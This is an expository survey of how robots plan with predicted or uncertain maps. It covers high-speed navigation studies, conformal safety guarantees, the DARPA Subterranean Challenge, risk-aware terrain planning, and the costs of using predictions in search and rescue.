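A wrong prediction becomes dangerous when it lets the robot drive too fast to stop within the space it has already seen. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, deliberately allow such speeds. They argue that requiring the robot to be able to stop within that space is often too cautious, because a robot with enough experience of hallways can predict free space around a turn.

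Their planner predicts the chance of a collision rather than a map. At each step it chooses the action $a$ that minimizes

$$J_a+h+J_c f_c,$$

where $J_a$ is the time the action takes, $h$ is the estimated time from there to the goal, $f_c$ is the probability that the action makes a later collision unavoidable, and $J_c$ is the penalty for a collision. To learn $f_c$, they placed a simulated car at random positions in known maps and chose an action. They then checked whether any sequence of three further actions, covering six metres, would avoid a crash.

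The planner compares a new situation with this record using four features: the distance to the nearest known obstacle, the average open distance ahead in a 60-degree cone, the length of clear space straight ahead, and the car's speed. It estimates the collision probability as

$$f_c=\frac{\alpha+\sum_i k_i y_i}{\alpha+\beta+\sum_i k_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if training example $i$ led to a collision and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is a weight that is larger for more similar examples. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as counts of imaginary past collisions and safe outcomes, respectively. They encode the stopping rule, with $\alpha$ zero if the car can stop in observed free space and positive if it can't.

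For example, suppose the car can't stop in time, and the designers set $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=1$. In a familiar hallway, the planner might find the equivalent of 100 similar examples with one collision, so $f_c=5/105\approx4.8\%$. In a forest, it might find the equivalent of only 0.1 examples and no collisions, so $f_c=4/5.1\approx78\%$, and the car slows down because the planner has little relevant data.

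In 25 simulated hallway maps, with a suitable collision penalty, the planner reached every goal without a crash and drove about 80% faster than one that followed the stopping rule. With low penalties, it crashed every time. Richter and colleagues also trained the planner on hallways alone and tested it on 25 maps that combined hallways with forest. All 25 runs succeeded with the built-in stopping rule, compared with 12% without it. However, 25 successful runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

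They then tested the planner on a radio-controlled car, which reached 8.2 m/s. An earlier version, described in *High-speed autonomous navigation of unknown environments using learned probabilities of collision* (Richter, Ware and Roy, 2014), had reached 4 m/s in unknown indoor spaces. On a cluttered laboratory course, the new planner reached the goal in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for the planner that followed the stopping rule. The new planner took most corners at up to about 3 m/s, while the other often slowed to about 1 m/s.

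The robot returns to caution only if it detects that a place is unfamiliar. A hospital corridor with a bed around the corner can have the same four feature values as an empty office corridor. The planner would then find many similar examples, and its built-in caution would have little effect. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that features must be descriptive enough to distinguish kinds of environment, but no feature could separate two buildings that look identical from the doorway.

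In the hallway tests, the faster car's stopping distance exceeded the observed free space by 5.75 metres on average. If a wall stood at the edge of that space and the car braked at 3 m/s², it would still hit the wall at about 5.9 m/s, which is a severe impact. Richter and colleagues chose small collision penalties to make the car drive aggressively, which may be acceptable for a small test car but not for a machine among patients.

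In *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps*, Katyal, Polevoy and colleagues (2020) used a small robotic car with a depth camera limited to 3 metres. A network expanded the car's map from 6 by 6 metres to 7.5 by 7.5 metres, and the planner treated the predicted cells like observed ones.

| Planning map | Maximum speed | Runs that reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|
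| Observed only | 3 m/s | 5 of 5 |
| Observed only | 4 m/s | 1 of 5 |
| With prediction | 4 m/s | 3 of 5 |
| With prediction, after more training in the same place | 4 m/s | 4 of 5 |

These results suggest that prediction helps, but there are too few runs to be confident. If prediction made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 1 and 3 successes would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The last row also doesn't measure performance in an unknown place, because the car had already collected data there.

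At 4 m/s, the planner used for comparison, which had no prediction, often drove into unknown space as though it were free and sometimes planned through walls the camera hadn't seen. Prediction made this risky planner crash less often, but that didn't show that a robot following the stopping rule could safely go faster. The only setting without failures was the slower one.

Katyal and colleagues also found that tiny false obstacles in the predicted map made the planner swerve or fail to find a path, so they added a filter to remove them. During training, they gave errors on occupied cells about five times the normal weight to make walls stand out. This changes what the output means. If there are two classes and errors on one have five times the weight, the best output for a cell with a 5% chance of being occupied is

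$$\frac{5\times0.05}{5\times0.05+0.95}\approx21\%.$$

Overstating the chance of an obstacle is the safer error, but a planner can't use such numbers as real frequencies without correcting them.

More recent systems give learned models still more control. *MAD* (2026) trains a drone's world model to reconstruct maps of nearby obstacles and visible areas. A learned controller then flies the drone using the model's latent state. It reached 5.05 m/s in real flights through a cluttered forest. SUPER, which has a backup path and a longer-range laser scanner, has flown about four times as fast. Reconstructing the maps improved MAD's training and lets engineers inspect what the model has learned, but no planner uses the maps to check the chosen movement. The paper leaves probabilistic map predictions and explicit safety filters to future work.

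### A guarantee for measured cells

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for planning with uncertain maps. The robot must reach a goal while staying at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. Its software uses camera images to estimate the probability of each label for each map cell, but these estimates can be wrong.

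The method keeps a set of possible labels for each map cell. In each of 50 simulated training environments where the correct labels are known, it finds the lowest probability the software gave to any correct label along a set of test paths. One minus this probability is the environment's score. Conformal prediction turns the 50 scores into a threshold $\hat s$, and each new cell's set contains every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat s$.

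Suppose $\hat s=0.98$, and the software gives a cell a 90% chance of being a tree, 6% a person, 3% free space and 1% a car. The set contains tree, person and free space, but not car. The planner uses the label with the largest safety distance, so the robot stays 4 metres away in case the "tree" is a person. If the planner can't find a route that keeps these distances, the robot moves to get better views and the planner tries again.

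Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this in 61 new simulated environments. They compared it with two planners, one that built sets by treating the software's probabilities as accurate and one that used only the most likely label.

| Planner | Required success rate | Actual success rate | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
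| Conformal sets | 85% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 95% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 90% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | None | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The conformal planner succeeded more often than required but took longer paths. At the 95% setting, it failed in 1 of 61 environments, though its true failure rate could be as high as about 7.5%. The other planners failed mostly when an object was partly hidden, as when a person stood behind trees and the map labelled the spot as a tree.

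Because each environment's score comes from its worst cell, the guarantee applies to a whole run. The probability that every measured cell's set contains the true label should be at least the chosen level. This avoids a common problem with guarantees for individual cells. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) notes that map data are correlated in space and time, which can push a robot's actual coverage below its target.

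But the guarantee doesn't cover cells that the robot has never sensed. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that any unmeasured cell within the sensor's range is free, and the planner also treats cells beyond that range as free. A bed 3 metres away behind a corner would be within the camera's 10-metre range but hidden from view, so the assumption would be false and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

The theorem also requires a sensor that covers every direction, a known robot position, stationary objects, and new environments of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. The simulated robot's camera covered only 90 degrees, but this caused no failures in the tests. When the researchers changed the trees and lighting, the share of runs in which every set contained the true label fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, below the required 90%. The share of successful trips fell less, from 96.7% to 93.4%.

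They also ran the planner on a real wheeled robot among people, cars, motorcycles and trees, using the threshold from the simulations. They report that the robot's path was 24.4 metres long at the 90% setting and 25.8 metres at 99%, but they do not report how often such trips would succeed.

The simulated robot of Sundarsingh and colleagues drove at no more than 1 m/s, and a faster one would also need to allow for braking. *KEPT* (2026) points out that earlier conformal planners, including those that use sets of map labels, don't include the distance needed to stop when a change in the map moves a danger zone. If a robot travelling at 4.9 m/s is 5 metres from a tree when the label set expands to include a person, the required distance grows from half a metre to 4 metres, leaving the robot 1 metre to stop. With the braking and reaction time used earlier for the drone, it would need 5 metres.

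## Search and rescue and other disaster response

After an earthquake or an explosion, a robot may have to search a building that nobody can safely enter. Generated views seem especially useful here because real ones are so hard to get. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) lists jobs that can threaten rescuers' lives and that robots could take over, such as searching for missing people and checking whether a collapsed building or mine is stable. Lu and colleagues made a similar case for GenEx with their taxi scene, where getting out to look would be dangerous.

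Robots are also slow in such places. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators at a burned chemical plant in Germany needed about ten minutes to drive a robot a short distance to a valve. Thick walls weaken radio signals, so a robot deep inside a building often can't send pictures out or get instructions from a person. A good prediction of which passage leads to more rooms could save it a long detour.

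### Damage breaks the patterns a model has learned

A model trained on intact buildings learns that floors are level, corridors continue and doors lead to rooms. After a collapse, a corridor may end in rubble and a door may open onto a drop. Smoke and floodwater also hide surfaces that the robot's sensors would normally measure, so the model has less sensor data when its predictions are least reliable.

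Suppose 2% of corridors were blocked in the training buildings, but 40% are blocked in a collapsed one. If damage changed only this overall rate, engineers could correct the model's prediction $p$ for a particular corridor by rescaling its odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.02/0.98}.$$

Suppose 2% of corridors were blocked in the buildings used for training, and 40% are blocked after a collapse. Correcting for that difference would raise a predicted 5% chance of a blocked corridor to 63%. But rescuers don't know what share of corridors is blocked when they arrive, and the correction assumes that visible clues mean the same as they did before the collapse. A long straight wall is good evidence that a corridor continues in an intact building, but after a collapse the wall may stop just out of sight.

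A network can struggle in an unfamiliar type of building even when nothing is damaged. In *Map completion from partial observation using the global structure* (2021), a network trained on simulated house plans had difficulty with the complex shapes of a real laboratory room. Lichtenfeld and colleagues expect object detectors to perform worse after a fire because training datasets contain few burned or deformed objects, but they haven't yet measured this.

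In a brief search, we found no published test of learned map prediction or generated views in a damaged building. *4CNet* (2024) reviews experiments in which map prediction produced more accurate maps and shorter trips, but the experiments took place in structured indoor spaces and repetitive underground tunnels. *SC-Explorer* (2022) sped up coverage by up to 73% by adding predicted shapes to its map, even though the predicted parts were only 50–75% precise. It keeps measurements and predictions in separate layers, so a person can check the predictions later.

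### How the best search robots chose where to go

Much of the public evidence on search robots comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the main scenario as giving rescuers information after a mine collapse or an earthquake, or when someone was lost or injured in a cave.

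In the September 2021 final, eight teams sent robots into a course in a Kentucky cavern with tunnel, city and cave sections. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team earned a point for identifying an object and locating it to within 5 metres. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots, and each team could submit at most 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

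*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top two teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each found 23 of the 40 objects and missed 17. CERBERUS won because it had reported its last object earlier. MARBLE scored 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and Coordinated Robotics and Robotika 2 each.

The leading teams built their maps mainly from laser scans, combined with motion sensors and often cameras. Several sent robots to boundaries between mapped and unmapped space. Explorer instead looked for surfaces that its cameras hadn't yet covered. In their summary of the other finalists, Tranzatto and colleagues mention predictive mapping only as Explorer's way of deciding where to drop radio relays. They don't mention predicted floor plans or generated views. Today's video generators didn't exist in 2021, so this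 omission isn't evidence that such predictions would have failed.

CERBERUS had an optimistic exploration planner and a cautious navigation planner. When one of its walking robots reached a gap between two construction cones that was too narrow for it, the exploration planner repeatedly chose a path through the gap, and the navigation planner rejected the path every time. The robot lost time because the navigation planner didn't send its reasons back to the exploration planner. A generated view could also be used to suggest routes, if a cautious planner could reject the unsafe ones.

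### How robots got stuck

The table shows how CERBERUS's four walking robots did in the final.

| Robot | Time in the course | Distance | Objects found | Share of time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 240 m | 8 | 31% |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 687 m | 8 | 69% |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 311 m | 1 | 34% |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 500 m | 6 | 58% |

The winning team's robots operated for slightly less than half of their combined time in the course. ANYmal 1 lost much of its time to an obstacle that moved into its path. When it couldn't get past after a while, its software started a retreat along the way it had come, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat. The robot was out of radio contact, so the supervisor didn't know it was still working, and it stayed there until the end. ANYmal 4 got stuck in a similar way, but it was within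 radio range, and the supervisor freed it.

Retreating along a known path is a sensible fallback if nothing moves. Tordesillas and colleagues' proof that a drone always has a safe path depends on the same assumption, which may not hold in a building that is still collapsing.

Other robots had failures that even a perfect picture of the next room wouldn't have prevented. In a preliminary run, a CERBERUS robot caught a foot in a railway track and shut down. CoSTAR sent eight robots to the final, but *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that faults in the robots' built-in walking and driving systems kept the team from deploying them as planned in the last round. Before the final, CSIRO Data61 burned out motors when a track lost its grip and kept spinning while the software tried to free the robot. At an earlier event, a tracked robot turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all the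 radio relays it was carrying, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021).

### Planning for bad ground

CoSTAR developed a planner called STEP to judge which ground a robot could cross. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, and *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that ran in the final.

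The robot combines its laser scans into a grid of ground heights, with an uncertainty for each cell. The software then scores each cell for hazards such as obstacles, high steps, slopes that could tip the robot over, slippery surfaces and sudden drops. A weighted average of these scores gives the cell's overall hazard score $R$, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Cells that are far away or poorly scanned have a larger $\sigma$.

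A planner that used only the mean could accept a small chance of disaster. Suppose crossing a slope has a cost of 1 in 95 of 100 equally likely cases, and a cost of 100 in the other five, when the robot slides off. The average is 5.95, so the planner would choose the slope over a detour that always has a cost of 20. STEP instead uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst share $1-\alpha$ of the cases. With $\alpha=0.9$, the slope's CVaR is the average of the worst ten cases, five at 100 and five at 1. This is 50.5, which is higher than 20, so the robot takes the detour.

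The general definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(R-z,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

The best $z$ is the cost that a share $\alpha$ of the cases don't exceed, and the fraction adds the average amount by which the remaining cases exceed it. STEP assumes that the hazard scores are independent and follow bell curves, which simplifies the formula to

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{1-\alpha},$$

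where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point with a share $\alpha$ of the curve to its left. The fraction is about 0.2 when $\alpha=0.1$ and about 1.75 when $\alpha=0.9$, so raising $\alpha$ makes uncertainty count for more.

For example, suppose a well-scanned route has $\mu=0.30$ and $\sigma=0.05$, while a poorly scanned one has $\mu=0.20$ and $\sigma=0.20$.

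| $\alpha$ | Cost of well-scanned route | Cost of poorly scanned route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The robot takes the poorly scanned route only at the lowest $\alpha$. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 simulated runs, with short paths at low $\alpha$ and long detours at high $\alpha$. In an abandoned subway, a high $\alpha$ closed narrow openings on the map and heavily penalized crossing unknown areas. STEP therefore discourages travel through unseen space, while the stopping rule keeps a robot's backup path out of it altogether. As the robot gets closer and scans the ground better, $\sigma$ falls, and a route it had avoided may become acceptable.

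One part of STEP handles holes in the laser scan, which may be drops or floor that the laser hasn't reached. Robots entering a new room often used to mistake unscanned floor for a drop. Dixit and colleagues' version marks a hole as a drop only after the robot has had a clear line of sight to it from sufficiently different positions.

After STEP plans a long route, a second planner works out the next few seconds of movement within the robot's physical limits. Its options include braking, and if every option leads to a collision, it slows the robot as much as possible. If the robot is trapped in an area that STEP rates too dangerous to cross, the software gradually raises the risk it allows until it finds a way out.

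The bell-curve assumption works much less well for a floor that either holds or gives way than for many small measurement errors. Suppose the floor has a 2% chance of collapsing, with a cost of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost in the worst 2% of cases is 1, but the simplified formula with $\alpha=0.98$ gives only 0.36. Dixit and colleagues also say that STEP can't anticipate falling debris or rubble that shifts under the robot. They show that it planned usable paths through six difficult parts of the final course, including a mock earthquake-damaged warehouse, but they don't compare its failure rate there with another planner's.

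### One person and many robots

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compares CSIRO Data61's robots with and without a human supervisor in 16 search missions totalling about ten hours. With a supervisor, the robots found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety incidents. In routine conditions, they scored similarly either way.

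Operators mostly let the robots drive themselves. They stepped in to send robots to promising areas or to guide them through places where the software tended to make mistakes. An imagined view could also help choose promising areas, so an experienced operator is the natural comparison for any future test.

The operator can also become a bottleneck. In the final, CERBERUS's supervisor scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. One robot had just sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes, because the team had set its alarm at half the official concentration. Robinson and colleagues report that CSIRO Data61 had to tolerate many false alarms from its object detectors in unfamiliar places, so a person checked every report before submitting it. If a generator added survivors who weren't there, the operator would have more to check, and in a real disaster a false report could send rescuers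 into danger needlessly.

### Robots in real disasters

By 2019, robots had taken part in 35 documented disaster responses, according to *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019), and drones had replaced ground robots as the standard tool. One reason is that rubble can block ground robots, as it did when a building collapsed in Cologne in 2009 (*Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall*, 2021). That paper also reports that robots tested in ideal conditions rarely reach real operations.

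The emergency at the German chemical plant shows what can prevent responders from using research software. Two weeks after a fire in November 2024, workers discovered an explosive gas in a damaged reactor. Someone had to open a valve to let in another gas that would make the reactor safe, but turning the valve might set off an explosion. The response team evacuated the area within about 200 metres of the reactor and sent in a tracked robot.

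Lichtenfeld and colleagues had already built a sensor box for this robot, with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software for mapping and exploration. They had to leave it behind because it needed a Wi-Fi link that they couldn't set up over that distance in time, and its housing couldn't withstand the corrosive air and firefighting water. The operators drove by remote control, using three of the robot's own cameras, while a member of the plant's crisis team helped them identify the reactor and the valve. An indoor drone meant to give them a second view lost too much radio signal and had to turn back.

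The robot opened the valve, and a second drone confirmed from outside that the gas was flowing. The operators knew where they were going and had help from someone who knew the building, so they had little need for a guess about its layout. The mission needed radio contact, a weatherproof robot and a tool that the plant's locksmith shop made for the valve. We found no technical report on a disaster deployment from 2025 or 2026.

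### Ordering the search or skipping rooms

A prediction could still help rescuers who have far more rooms to search than robots. Suppose a damaged complex has 1,000 rooms, 200 of them occupied, and the robots together search one room a minute. A model marks each room as probably occupied or probably empty. It wrongly marks 4 of the occupied rooms (2%) as empty and 200 of the 800 empty rooms as occupied. The robots therefore have one list of 396 probably occupied rooms and another of 604 probably empty rooms.

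| Use of the prediction | Average wait, 196 correctly marked rooms | Average wait, 4 wrongly marked rooms | Length of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Search probably occupied rooms first | 3.3 hours | 11.6 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Skip probably empty rooms | 3.3 hours | Never reached | 6.6 hours |

Ordering the search gets robots to 196 rooms five hours sooner on average, but people in the other four rooms wait more than three hours longer, and some may die because of the delay. Skipping the second list saves ten hours of searching but leaves those four rooms unsearched.

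The 2% error rate would probably have been measured in intact buildings. If damage raised it to 20%, the model would wrongly mark 40 occupied rooms as empty. Searching in the model's order would still cut the average wait for an occupied room from 8.3 hours to 4.7, but skipping the rooms marked empty would leave all 40 unsearched. Even if the model's labels were no better than chance, searching in its order would do no harm on average. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 2%, the designers would need to test the model on about 150 occupied rooms in similarly damaged buildings without a single mistake, and we found no such test.

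Robots will skip the rooms late in the search order if time runs out. If their batteries last only six hours, they won't reach the last four rooms under either plan. The map should label those rooms "not searched" instead of "empty" so that someone else can search them.

Other buildings may also need searching. On the second list, the robots would search 604 rooms to reach 4 occupied ones, or about 151 rooms for each. If more than one room in 151 is occupied in the building next door, and the robots can get there quickly, it makes sense to search that building first. The people in the four rooms would then wait even longer, but their rooms would stay on the list.

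### What a lost robot costs

Losing a robot slows the search, which is a reason to limit its risks even though it is replaceable and may reasonably take risks that a rescuer shouldn't. Suppose a bolder setting makes each robot 20% faster but gives it a probability $p$ of breaking down at the start. On average, the team searches faster only if $1.2(1-p)>1$, so $p$ must be below about 17%. If breakdowns come on average halfway through, the limit is about 33%.

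The same calculation applies to the 604 rooms marked as probably empty. If each room carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing a robot, searching them all would lose about 0.6 robots on average and reach four occupied rooms. That is about one robot lost for every seven occupied rooms reached, which most rescue services would presumably accept.

These calculations assume that a crash harms only the robot. In the chemical plant, a dropped tool or a hard knock against the reactor could have caused an explosion, and in a collapsed building a robot may hit a trapped person or bring down loose debris. In those places, a wrong prediction that sends a robot quickly into unseen space can do far more harm than the loss of the robot. Predictions can still help choose the next room, as long as the robot follows the stopping rule on the way there.
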